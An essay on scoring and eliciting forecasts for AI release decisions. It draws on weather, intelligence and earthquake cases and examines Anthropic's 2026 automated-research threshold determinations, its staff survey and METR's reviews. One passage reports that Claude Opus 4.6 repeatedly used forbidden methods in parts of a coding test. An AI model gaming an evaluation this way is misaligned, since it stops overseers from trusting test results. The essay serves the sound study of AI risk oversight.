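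The wording of a question can also affect who gets credit. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count because the models were already out, so the score will understate how well someone who had predicted government action that summer understood the situation.

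### Agreement with later evidence

A committee could also compare early forecasts with what better-informed people believe later. This gives an answer sooner than waiting for a catastrophe, but the answer may change. In February 2026, *AI 2027* looked too fast, judging by the quantities it had forecast. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the same scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, but a company that had promoted forecasters based on the first might have regretted those promotions after the second.

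The Forecasting Research Institute uses a version of this method for questions that have no clear answer. Its panel defines the arrival of artificial general intelligence partly by whether more than half of the panelists agree that it exists, so a forecaster has to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. This difference is easy to miss. The institute had to correct its early report on the panel after readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that it had treated predictions about the panel's later votes as ordinary forecasts. If the panelists all come to share the same mistake, this method rewards forecasters who predicted that mistake.

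A forecaster's revisions can be evidence of their skill before anyone knows the outcome. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that they respond too slowly to evidence. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April, August and November 2026, which fits Mowshowitz's complaint. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. With monthly forecasts, a committee could apply this check to its own staff within a year or two. It would catch people who are slow to change their minds but miss a forecaster who was wrong from the start and had received no evidence against their view.

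## How rewards and blame change what forecasters say

Once a company starts grading its forecasters, they will adjust their forecasts to get better grades. Rewarding decisiveness may identify people who can tell dangerous models from safe ones, or it may lead everyone to write 0% where they would have written 3%. Rewarding caution can also distort forecasts. Under the Brier score, honest forecasting is the best strategy only for someone who wants the best expected score, and most employees would rather get a promotion or avoid blame.

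### Contests with one winner

Suppose two forecasters are competing for one job, which will go to whoever has the better Brier score on the next release. The first thinks there is a 2% chance that the model will cause serious harm and knows that her rival will say 1%. If she says 2%, she beats him only if the model causes serious harm, so by her own estimate she has a 2% chance of getting the job. Saying 0.5% raises that chance to 98%, because she then wins if the model causes no serious harm. The lie worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.000225, but it moves her forecast from above a 1% release threshold to below it.

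*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the original version of this example, with beliefs of 80% and 90%. Scoring people on more forecasts doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose ten people all believe that each of 30 models has a 2% chance of causing harm. If everyone is honest, they tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. If one of them says 0% every time, that person wins outright whenever all 30 models are harmless, which has a 55% chance of happening. The logarithmic score doesn't prevent this, even though its penalty for a wrong 0% is infinite, because coming last in the contest is no worse than coming second.

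Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their own score and beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, which makes well-calibrated people look overconfident to anyone who takes their numbers at face value. Lichtendahl and Winkler also showed how a decision-maker can correct for this exaggeration, but a release committee would first have to work out how much each of its forecasters cares about beating the others.

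People do play contests this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. He told interviewers that he modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The Good Judgment Project also rewarded rank, giving its top 2% the title of superforecaster and a paid trip to a conference. The superforecasters' strong scores the following year suggest that the contest rewarded real skill too, although by then they were working in elite teams.

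Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Exaggerating has roughly the same effect as extremizing away from one half, so it carries the same danger for rare events.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Such a contest has a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many probabilities to choose from, so some false reports must do just as well as the truth. Their repair is to add a lottery. With n forecasters,

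chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The comparison with everyone else's average comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so the only way to improve their chance is to improve their own expected score, which means telling the truth. With several independent events, the organisers hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

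For rare harms, the lottery needs a very large number of models before the more accurate forecaster is almost certain to win. The forecaster who believes the risk is 2% has a 50.005% chance of beating her rival if she says 2% and a 49.994% chance if she says 0.5%, so honesty helps her only slightly. If the true risk is 2%, someone who says 2% would need more than 50 million independent models to have a 95% chance of beating someone who always says 0.5%. With the beta score for a 1% threshold, scaled to fit the lottery, the number is still about 140,000. The lottery is better suited to questions such as benchmark results, where forecasts differ by more and the answers arrive quickly.

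Paying each forecaster according to their own score is simpler. Witkowski and colleagues say this is rare outside laboratories, partly because one large prize attracts more attention and is easier to administer. A company with ten forecasters could manage ten payments, but if it had only one promotion to offer, the forecasters would still be competing for it.

### Audiences that punish one kind of mistake

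Commercial weather forecasters have a reason to overstate the chance of rain, because people blame the forecast when they get soaked but hardly notice when they carry an umbrella on a dry day. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes an article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who reported that when the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told Silver that if its rain forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble".

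*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 of the channel's forecasts for 42 places with the weather that followed. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, so the "wet bias", or tendency to overstate the chance of rain, was concentrated in the low probabilities. Those are also the probabilities that matter most to a committee with a low threshold.

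The motive for the bias is less certain than the bias itself. Silver calls it deliberate in a passage from his book that a reader quoted on Econlib (2014). But Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, thought the channel's software might be responsible. Forecasters set the probability of rain indirectly. They changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and the software adjusted the numbers to match. It seemed to treat all chances below 30% as nearly the same.

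The bias later shrank. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. The channel's next-day forecasts were too high by 3.2 percentage points in the cool months and 0.6 in the warm ones, while the government's National Weather Service's were too low by 1.7 and 3.0 points. In California and Nevada, it rained about 16% of the time after the channel said 20%. Those forecasts cover different places and longer lead times than the ones behind the 5.5% figure, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who had learned to read the channel's 20% as 5.5% would have badly underestimated the chance of rain in those two states.

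Bickel and colleagues report that the channel also deliberately avoided saying 50%, because it believed viewers would take that to mean it didn't know. In the earlier data, its eight-day forecasts gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance 95 times. So although the channel was overcautious about small chances of rain, it sounded more decisive than it should have when the chance was near 50%.

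Forecasters can cause harm when they hide uncertainty for fear of looking ignorant. In April 1997 the National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would rise to 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could hold back 52. Its past errors implied about a 35% chance that the water would top the levees. But it published only the 49-foot forecast, because the forecasters were afraid that the public would lose confidence if they admitted uncertainty. The river reached 54 feet and damaged or destroyed more than three-quarters of the city's homes. Curry calls the forecast terrific, and it was within 10% of the true height, but the city also needed to know about the 35% chance of a flood.

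### Cautious analysts in Canada

Intelligence analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, graded 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The analysts recorded their probabilities in internal versions of their reports, and experts outside their division later checked what had happened.

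The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by Tetlock. These results leave out the fifth of numerical forecasts that were too vague to grade clearly. Including them, with partial or uncertain outcomes, only worsens the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090.

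The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Their probabilities were typically too cautious by 7.1 percentage points on the questions that mattered more to policymakers and by 4.4 on the others. They were also more cautious on harder questions. Even so, they rarely gave a probability between 40% and 60%.

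Mandel and Barnes then corrected the forecasts by extremizing them away from one half by a factor of 2.2. The typical gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A simpler version, which moved each forecast to another point on the analysts' own scale, reduced the gap to 4.6. Because Mandel and Barnes chose the correction using the same forecasts, it would probably help less with new ones.

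This kind of caution is easy to correct because the analysts could still tell likely events from unlikely ones. The correction was reasonable for questions where "yes" and "no" were both common answers, but it would be dangerous in a release decision because it turns a 10% risk into 0.8%, and the simpler version turns it into 0%. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction.

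Mandel and Barnes attribute the Canadian analysts' underconfidence to accountability. Tetlock's experts, who knew their answers would be anonymous, were overconfident. Mandel and Barnes also cite an experiment in which people became less overconfident when they had to answer for their predictions. The explanation is plausible, but the analysts and Tetlock's experts differed in many other ways, and nobody assigned them to be accountable or anonymous.

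### Reviews that start with a disaster

People often examine forecasts only after something has gone badly wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that this makes always predicting calamity a worthwhile strategy for forecasters.

They demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each partly predictable and partly random. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part. Another forecaster always predicts the long-run average, which is zero. An "extremist" knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5, a very large exaggeration on this scale. The table gives their average errors.

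| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the least accurate forecaster overall but the most accurate on the extreme cases. Luck accounts for two-thirds of the variation in this simulation, so very high outcomes usually require a lot of luck, which no honest forecaster could have predicted. The highest 5% of outcomes average about 2.1. The perfect forecaster predicted about 0.7 for them and the extremist about 3.2, which happens to be closer.

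The same thing would happen with the thousand invented models if a company reviewed only the 20 that caused harm. Someone who had said 100% for every model would have a perfect Brier score of 0, and the sharp, calibrated forecaster would have 0.70. Over all thousand models, the first scores 0.98 and the second 0.017.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that even sorting the cases by outcome biases the comparison. Sorting them by forecast is safe, for example by counting how many of the models given a 0.2% risk went on to cause harm. Lerch and colleagues also recommend proper scores that give extra weight to extreme events, as long as the scores cover every case.

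When no disaster occurs, the forecasters who gave it the lowest probability score best. A company could therefore promote its optimists for years and then, after one accident, replace them with people who had always predicted disaster. Mandel and Barnes use a borrowed term, "accountability ping-pong", for this habit of overcorrecting for the latest mistake, and suggest that an objective scorecard might reduce it.

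### L'Aquila

In early 2009 a series of small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila, and on 31 March a government commission met to assess the danger. The members reportedly concluded that the tremors didn't make a major earthquake more likely, according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, had gone further in a television interview, saying scientists had assured him the situation was good because the tremors were releasing energy. According to Oskin's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*, he said this before the commission met, and earthquake experts later found no validity in it. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

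Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with contributing to 29 of the deaths. According to Eos, they were accused of assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring the public, which is different from failing to predict an earthquake. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court cleared the six experts in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. In November 2015 Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the experts' acquittal (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

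The courts eventually separated the scientists' analysis from the official's reassurance, but other scientists had become more cautious before then. On 31 January 2013, after a week of tremors, thousands of people in the Garfagnana region of Tuscany spent the night in cars and shelters, and no major earthquake came. BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013) quotes a civil protection agency spokesperson as saying that scientists were now protecting themselves. The spokesperson said that if they thought the risk was between zero and 40%, they would report 40%, even if they believed it was closer to zero.

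That is the impression of someone who received the forecasts, and nobody had measured the change. The trial may not be the whole explanation. Blitz Quotidiano (2013) reports that people in Garfagnana had left their homes after a similar alert in January 1985, long before L'Aquila. No earthquake followed then either, and the civil protection agency was accused of causing a false alarm. The head of Italy's geophysics institute thought the 2013 message was garbled as it passed between the scientists and the local councils. One council told residents on Twitter to sleep away from home.

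If people learn to ignore warnings after false alarms, shading a risk upward eventually defeats its purpose. These cases give only weak evidence about whether people do. Garfagnana's residents left their homes in 2013 despite a false alarm in 1985, but they had gone a long time, 28 years, between the two. One mother told the BBC that she would probably have stayed at home if she hadn't had children. The Weather Channel's website had more than 20 million monthly users in Bickel and Kim's study and more than 41 million in the later one. The wet bias therefore didn't drive its audience away, although many users may have discounted its forecasts. A release committee may tolerate fewer false alarms, since each one delays a product.

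### When the employer wants to release

Forecasters warn more when viewers resent being caught in the rain or prosecutors punish reassurance. An AI company with a finished model to sell can lead them to warn less.

Suppose a forecaster's warning would stop a release and earn them an amount of blame A for the delay. If they reassure the committee instead, they face a much larger blame B, but only if the model causes harm and someone traces the mistake back to them. Let p be the probability of harm and d the chance that someone traces it. Warning is the better choice for the forecaster personally when

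p > A / (d × B)

If B is 99 times A and someone would always trace a mistake to the forecaster, the forecaster's personal threshold is 1.01%, practically the same as the committee's. If the chance of tracing it is only one in ten, because harm takes years to appear or many people signed the report, the personal threshold rises to 10.1%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% would then be better off reporting a risk below 1%. A criminal trial like the one in L'Aquila could make B 10,000 times A. Even with a one in ten chance of tracing, the personal threshold would fall to 0.1%, and the same forecaster would gain by stopping models that the committee should release.

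Outside testers have less to lose from a delay, but they may still want the company to invite them back.

Scoring every forecast has the strongest support of the possible remedies. It removes the bias that Lerch and colleagues described, and the Canadian study shows that an organisation can score its ordinary working forecasts and find a fault it can correct. Mandel and Barnes say that intelligence agencies seldom keep such scores, partly because many analysts resist using numbers. An AI company would have to include forecasts about the models it withheld, at least on questions that further testing could settle.

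The evidence for anonymity is more mixed. If managers don't know who gave a warning, they can't punish that person for the delay. But Tetlock's anonymous experts were overconfident, and the accountable analysts in Canada erred on the side of caution. A company could hide forecasters' names from the managers who want to launch, and have someone outside that chain of command keep the names for scoring. That would preserve some accountability, though none of these studies tested this arrangement.

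Recording each person's view before the decision would help separate the analysis from what executives later say about it. In L'Aquila, a written probability from each expert would have given the courts something to compare with De Bernardinis's interview. In Grand Forks, publishing the 35% chance of flooding might have persuaded the city to raise its flood walls with sandbags. But people know about these cases because they ended in disaster, so the cases can't show how often recording dissent leads to a better decision.

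## When staff judgments carried the decision: Anthropic in 2026

Before one release decision in 2026, Anthropic recorded what its staff thought, and outsiders later checked how it had used their answers. In February the company had to determine whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Its policy at the time called this threshold AI R&D-4. A model that crossed it might speed up AI research so much that the company's methods for assessing and limiting risk could no longer keep up.

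### When the tests ran out

Anthropic had built tests using tasks that an entry-level researcher can do. If a model failed them, the company could rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests.

| Task | Pass mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times, or 427 with experimental tools |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
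| Scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests | 66% |

Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer helped to rule out the threshold. It ruled the threshold out based mainly on staff impressions of the model and a survey of 16 technical employees. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision, as the company's policy required.

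The company had counted the test scores as cautiously as it could, using the highest score that any version of the model achieved, as it had with Opus 4. It handled the survey differently.

### The survey of sixteen

In the survey, Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through long tasks). Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

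Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify their views. It had some reason to, because several had given inconsistent answers. For example, someone might say that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In February's *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), it wrote that "none of the participants" believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, and it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

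METR, which had seen the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, found that this was inaccurate because one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't say. Anthropic was expected to correct the report, so METR dropped this objection from an updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026).

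METR still had several complaints about the survey in its updated review. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and the key question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this could nudge people toward reassuring answers. It also worried that people might feel more pressure to reassure in a conversation than on a form, although nothing in the summaries suggested that Anthropic had pushed anyone hard.

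Questioning only the five people biases the result even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose four of the 16 really think the model is ready, and everyone has a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, 5.6 people will say yes, of whom 3.2 mean it and 2.4 don't. A careful follow-up with everyone who said yes removes the 2.4 mistaken answers but misses the 0.8 people who meant yes and said no. This kind of follow-up can only lower the number of worried people. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by questioning all 16.

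If Anthropic had treated staff answers the way it treated test scores, the two people who said "already possible" would have been enough to prevent the rule-out. That would have given every employee a veto, including those who had misunderstood the question. But high test scores can also mislead. Opus 4.6, for example, repeatedly used forbidden methods in two parts of a coding test. Anthropic still kept the most worrying test results, while asking only the most worried staff to reconsider their answers.

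### What "under 50%" leaves open

The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A decisive forecaster who put the chance at 0.1% had to tick the same box as a cautious one who put it at 49%. METR considered this a significant problem and suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

These answers can't settle whether a model is below a 1% release threshold. The survey was about an ability, while the release threshold is about serious harm, so a committee would have to connect the two. If harm can come only through this ability,

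risk of serious harm = chance that the model has the ability × chance of serious harm if it does

If we know only that the first number, the chance of the ability, is below 50%, we can be sure the risk is below 1% only if the second number is 2% or less. If the second number were 10%, the committee would need to know whether the chance of the ability was below 10%, and it could not learn that from any of the 16 answers. Anthropic wrote that the probabilities were difficult to assess and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood.

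No pooling rule can recover the missing information. The survey results would be the same whether all 16 people privately put the probability at 0.1% or 15 did and the other put it at 49%, but the mean would be 0.1% in the first case and 3.2% in the second.

A larger survey, which METR also recommended, would help only if the extra people had different information. Suppose a committee starts with a 10% chance that the model has the ability. It expects everyone to answer "unlikely" if the model lacks the ability. It also sees a one-in-five chance that everyone would answer "unlikely" even if the model had it, because nobody has yet built the right tools. If everyone does answer "unlikely", the odds that the model has the ability fall from 1:9 to 1:45, or about 2.2%. Asking 160 people with the same blind spot would still give 2.2%. To get below 1%, the committee would have to put the chance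 of a shared mistake below about 9%.

Experimental tools more than doubled Opus 4.6's best result on the low-level coding task, which gave some reason to worry that staff could all be making the same mistake. METR was especially sceptical that staff could judge how far a model they had hardly used would improve with better tools. METR's earlier experiments with software developers had also made it doubt people's estimates of how AI affects their own work.

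METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had largely automated a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. That public use came after the release, so it couldn't have informed the decision in February. Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer, but that doesn't make the survey good evidence for it.

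Anthropic acknowledged some of these weaknesses. It called the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models to cross the threshold soon. The decision also mattered less because crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic published a report of this kind anyway on 10 February, shortly after the release. It had promised such reports for its most capable models so that it wouldn't have to rely on subjective judgments about what they could do.

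But the description of the evidence became sharper as it was summarised. The staff's first answers were split 11 to 5. After the follow-up they were 15 to 0, with one missing, and in the risk report they became "none of the participants". This can happen without anyone exaggerating their own forecast. An executive who read only the last version would see a unanimous panel, but couldn't tell whether its members were nearly certain or only slightly more doubtful than not.

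### A stronger model and a different question

By April, Anthropic had a new policy and a new threshold, "compressing two years of progress into one". It applied this threshold to Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it made available only to selected partners. Anthropic found that the model's abilities had grown faster than the earlier trend, but attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research. It concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold. It acknowledged that its staff's reports were subjective and not necessarily reliable.

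Todd (2026) notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one of 18 Anthropic employees surveyed said Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher. Two of 16 had initially said the same about Opus 4.6, so the share fell from 12.5% to 5.6% even though the new model was stronger. These samples are too small to support the comparison. If the 18 were a random sample of the staff, one "yes" would be consistent with anywhere from about 0.1% to 27% of all staff holding that view.

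The question also no longer matched the threshold. AI might double the pace of research by helping everyone a little with every task, without being able to replace anyone. It might also replace entry-level researchers but barely change the pace at a company where progress depends mostly on computing power.

Estimates of productivity have a similar problem. In February the 16 employees said that Opus 4.6 made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%, or twice as productive. That sounds like two years of progress in one, but individual productivity and the pace of research can differ a lot. Suppose AI makes half of the work in a research project four times as fast and doesn't help with the other half. The project then takes

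0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625

of the original time, so it goes only 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast.

The essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked Anthropic to define what surveys of staff productivity measure. It suggested that named leaders give their own estimates of the speed-up, and that a third party survey or interview the staff.

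Even surveys by outsiders depend on what respondents have in mind. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, and they estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, perhaps because they remembered its earlier findings that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. METR saw tentative reasons to think the overall estimates were too high.

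People also disagreed about what more objective data showed. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

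### August: "not yet twice as fast"

Anthropic changed the threshold again in the summer. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version that took effect in July. It has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in AI capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

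The words "or expects" allow a forecast to trigger the threshold before anyone can measure the speed-up.

Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI assistance was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026). *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", and said it had no plans to release a more powerful internal model called "Model 2".

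METR read a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report along with other internal data. In November it published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought the public version understated the acceleration and considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

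Anthropic and METR may have disagreed less than this suggests. If an analyst's best estimate is that research is going 1.7 times as fast, with a 25% chance that it is going more than twice as fast, the analyst could honestly write either "we do not yet believe it is twice as fast" or "it is plausible that it is twice as fast". The first statement is sharper and the second more hedged, but neither includes the 25% estimate.

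The missing number matters because a committee might want to act well before a crossing becomes likely. If missing a crossing is 9 times as bad as declaring one too early, the committee should act once the chance reaches 10%. It would therefore act if told the chance was 25%, but might wait another three months if told only "not yet". "Plausible" is a better warning, but some readers will take it to mean 5% and others 40%.

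### November: an estimate on the line

On the same day, METR published its own estimate of the speed-up. Its staff had spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). They also used employee surveys, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Outsiders were now weighing staff opinions alongside other kinds of evidence.

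METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was an index that puts models' scores on many benchmarks onto one scale:

| Analysis | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
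| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The estimate also depended on which models were included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anyone who could see only the released models therefore had reason to think the threshold was further away.

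METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic would not have crossed the line if AI's own contribution had to reach a factor of two. The July wording requires overall progress to double and AI to be a plausible cause, so the same evidence could count as a crossing. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the line.

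The public can't fully check any of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment, much as they had to trust Anthropic's in February, although METR took no payment from the company and published its range.

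In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

### Sharp answers near a threshold

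A sharp answer is most useful when the evidence is far from the threshold. If METR had estimated a speed-up of 1.1, with a range of 1.0 to 1.2, a committee would have needed to know little more than "not twice as fast." METR's actual estimate was about two, with a wide range, so a confident "yes" or "no" would have hidden roughly even odds. The range was more informative than either answer, even though it allowed for anything from a one-third speed-up to a tripling.

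Anthropic expressed growing doubt during the year, calling its rule-out "more tenuous" in February and its confidence lower than ever in April. But it reached the same conclusion each time and gave no numbers, so readers can't tell whether its confidence fell from 99% to 95% or from 80% to 55%. If the Responsible Scaling Officer had published a probability with each decision, such as 5% in February and 20% in April, outsiders could have seen the threshold approaching and asked at what probability the company would act.

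A threshold that depends on expected progress also makes the choice of forecaster more important. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A company that relied on forecasters who stayed close to the historical rate would have declared the crossing later, while one that relied on forecasters who always expect rapid change might have wrongly declared it in April.

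It would be easy to conclude from November that the reassuring employees in February had been mistaken, but the two decisions were about different things:

| Date | What Anthropic was judging | Threshold | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work | Not crossed |
| April | Mythos Preview | Compresses two years of progress into one | Not crossed, with less confidence |
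| August | Its models in mid-July | Overall progress doubles, observed or expected, plausibly because of AI | Research not yet twice as fast |
| November | Its overall rate of progress and future models | Same as in August | Met, on expected progress |

In February, someone could consistently have predicted both that Opus 4.6 wouldn't replace an entry-level researcher by May and that later models would double the pace of research by the end of the year. In its review of the February report, METR had warned that asking about replacement could miss such a speedup. AI could carry out all the experiments while people still chose the direction of the research, and progress could then speed up enormously without full automation.

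It is fairest to judge the February answers by the question staff actually faced. In late April, almost three months later, METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, so the people who said "under 50%" appear to have been right. Because they all had to tick the same box instead of writing down percentages, Anthropic can't score them individually or start to learn which of its staff can tell a remote possibility from a near toss-up. With percentages, a forecast of 0.1% would have earned an almost perfect Brier score of 0.000001, and a forecast of 49% would have earned 0.24.

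## How unequal are the costs of the two errors?

Anthropic's survey reduced each employee's judgment to something close to a yes-or-no vote. A committee can make good use of votes, but it has to decide how many "unsafe" votes should stop a release. That number depends partly on how much worse a wrong release is than a wrong refusal, which people can disagree about even when they agree about everything else.

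### How many votes should stop a release?

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, derived the best rule for someone who must choose between two options after consulting several experts. If an expert is right a share s of the time, their vote gets the weight

weight = ln(s / (1 − s))

An expert who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, and one who is right half the time has a weight of zero. Let b be the base rate of harmful models. The committee should refuse the release when

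total weight of "unsafe" votes − total weight of "safe" votes + ln(b / (1 − b)) + ln(L / C) > 0

The third term favours release when harmful models are rare. The last favours refusal when a wrong release is worse than a wrong refusal.

Suppose nine people vote independently, each is right 80% of the time, and 2% of models are harmful. With a 1% threshold, a wrong release is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, so the last two terms are −3.89 and 4.60 and nearly cancel. The best rule is then a simple majority, because the total is 2.09 with five "unsafe" votes, so the committee refuses the model, and −0.68 with four, so it releases the model.

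If a wrong release is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1% and the last term rises to 6.91. It now takes four "unsafe" votes to stop the release, so making the stakes ten times higher has changed the number needed by one.

The bar moves so little because each vote is strong evidence. When one person switches from "safe" to "unsafe", the odds that the model is harmful become 16 times higher. A committee with a panel like this can be quite vague about its costs:

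| How many times as bad a wrong release is | "Unsafe" votes needed to refuse |
|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 6 |
| 13 to 195 | 5 |
| 197 to 3,135 | 4 |
| 3,137 to 50,175 | 3 |

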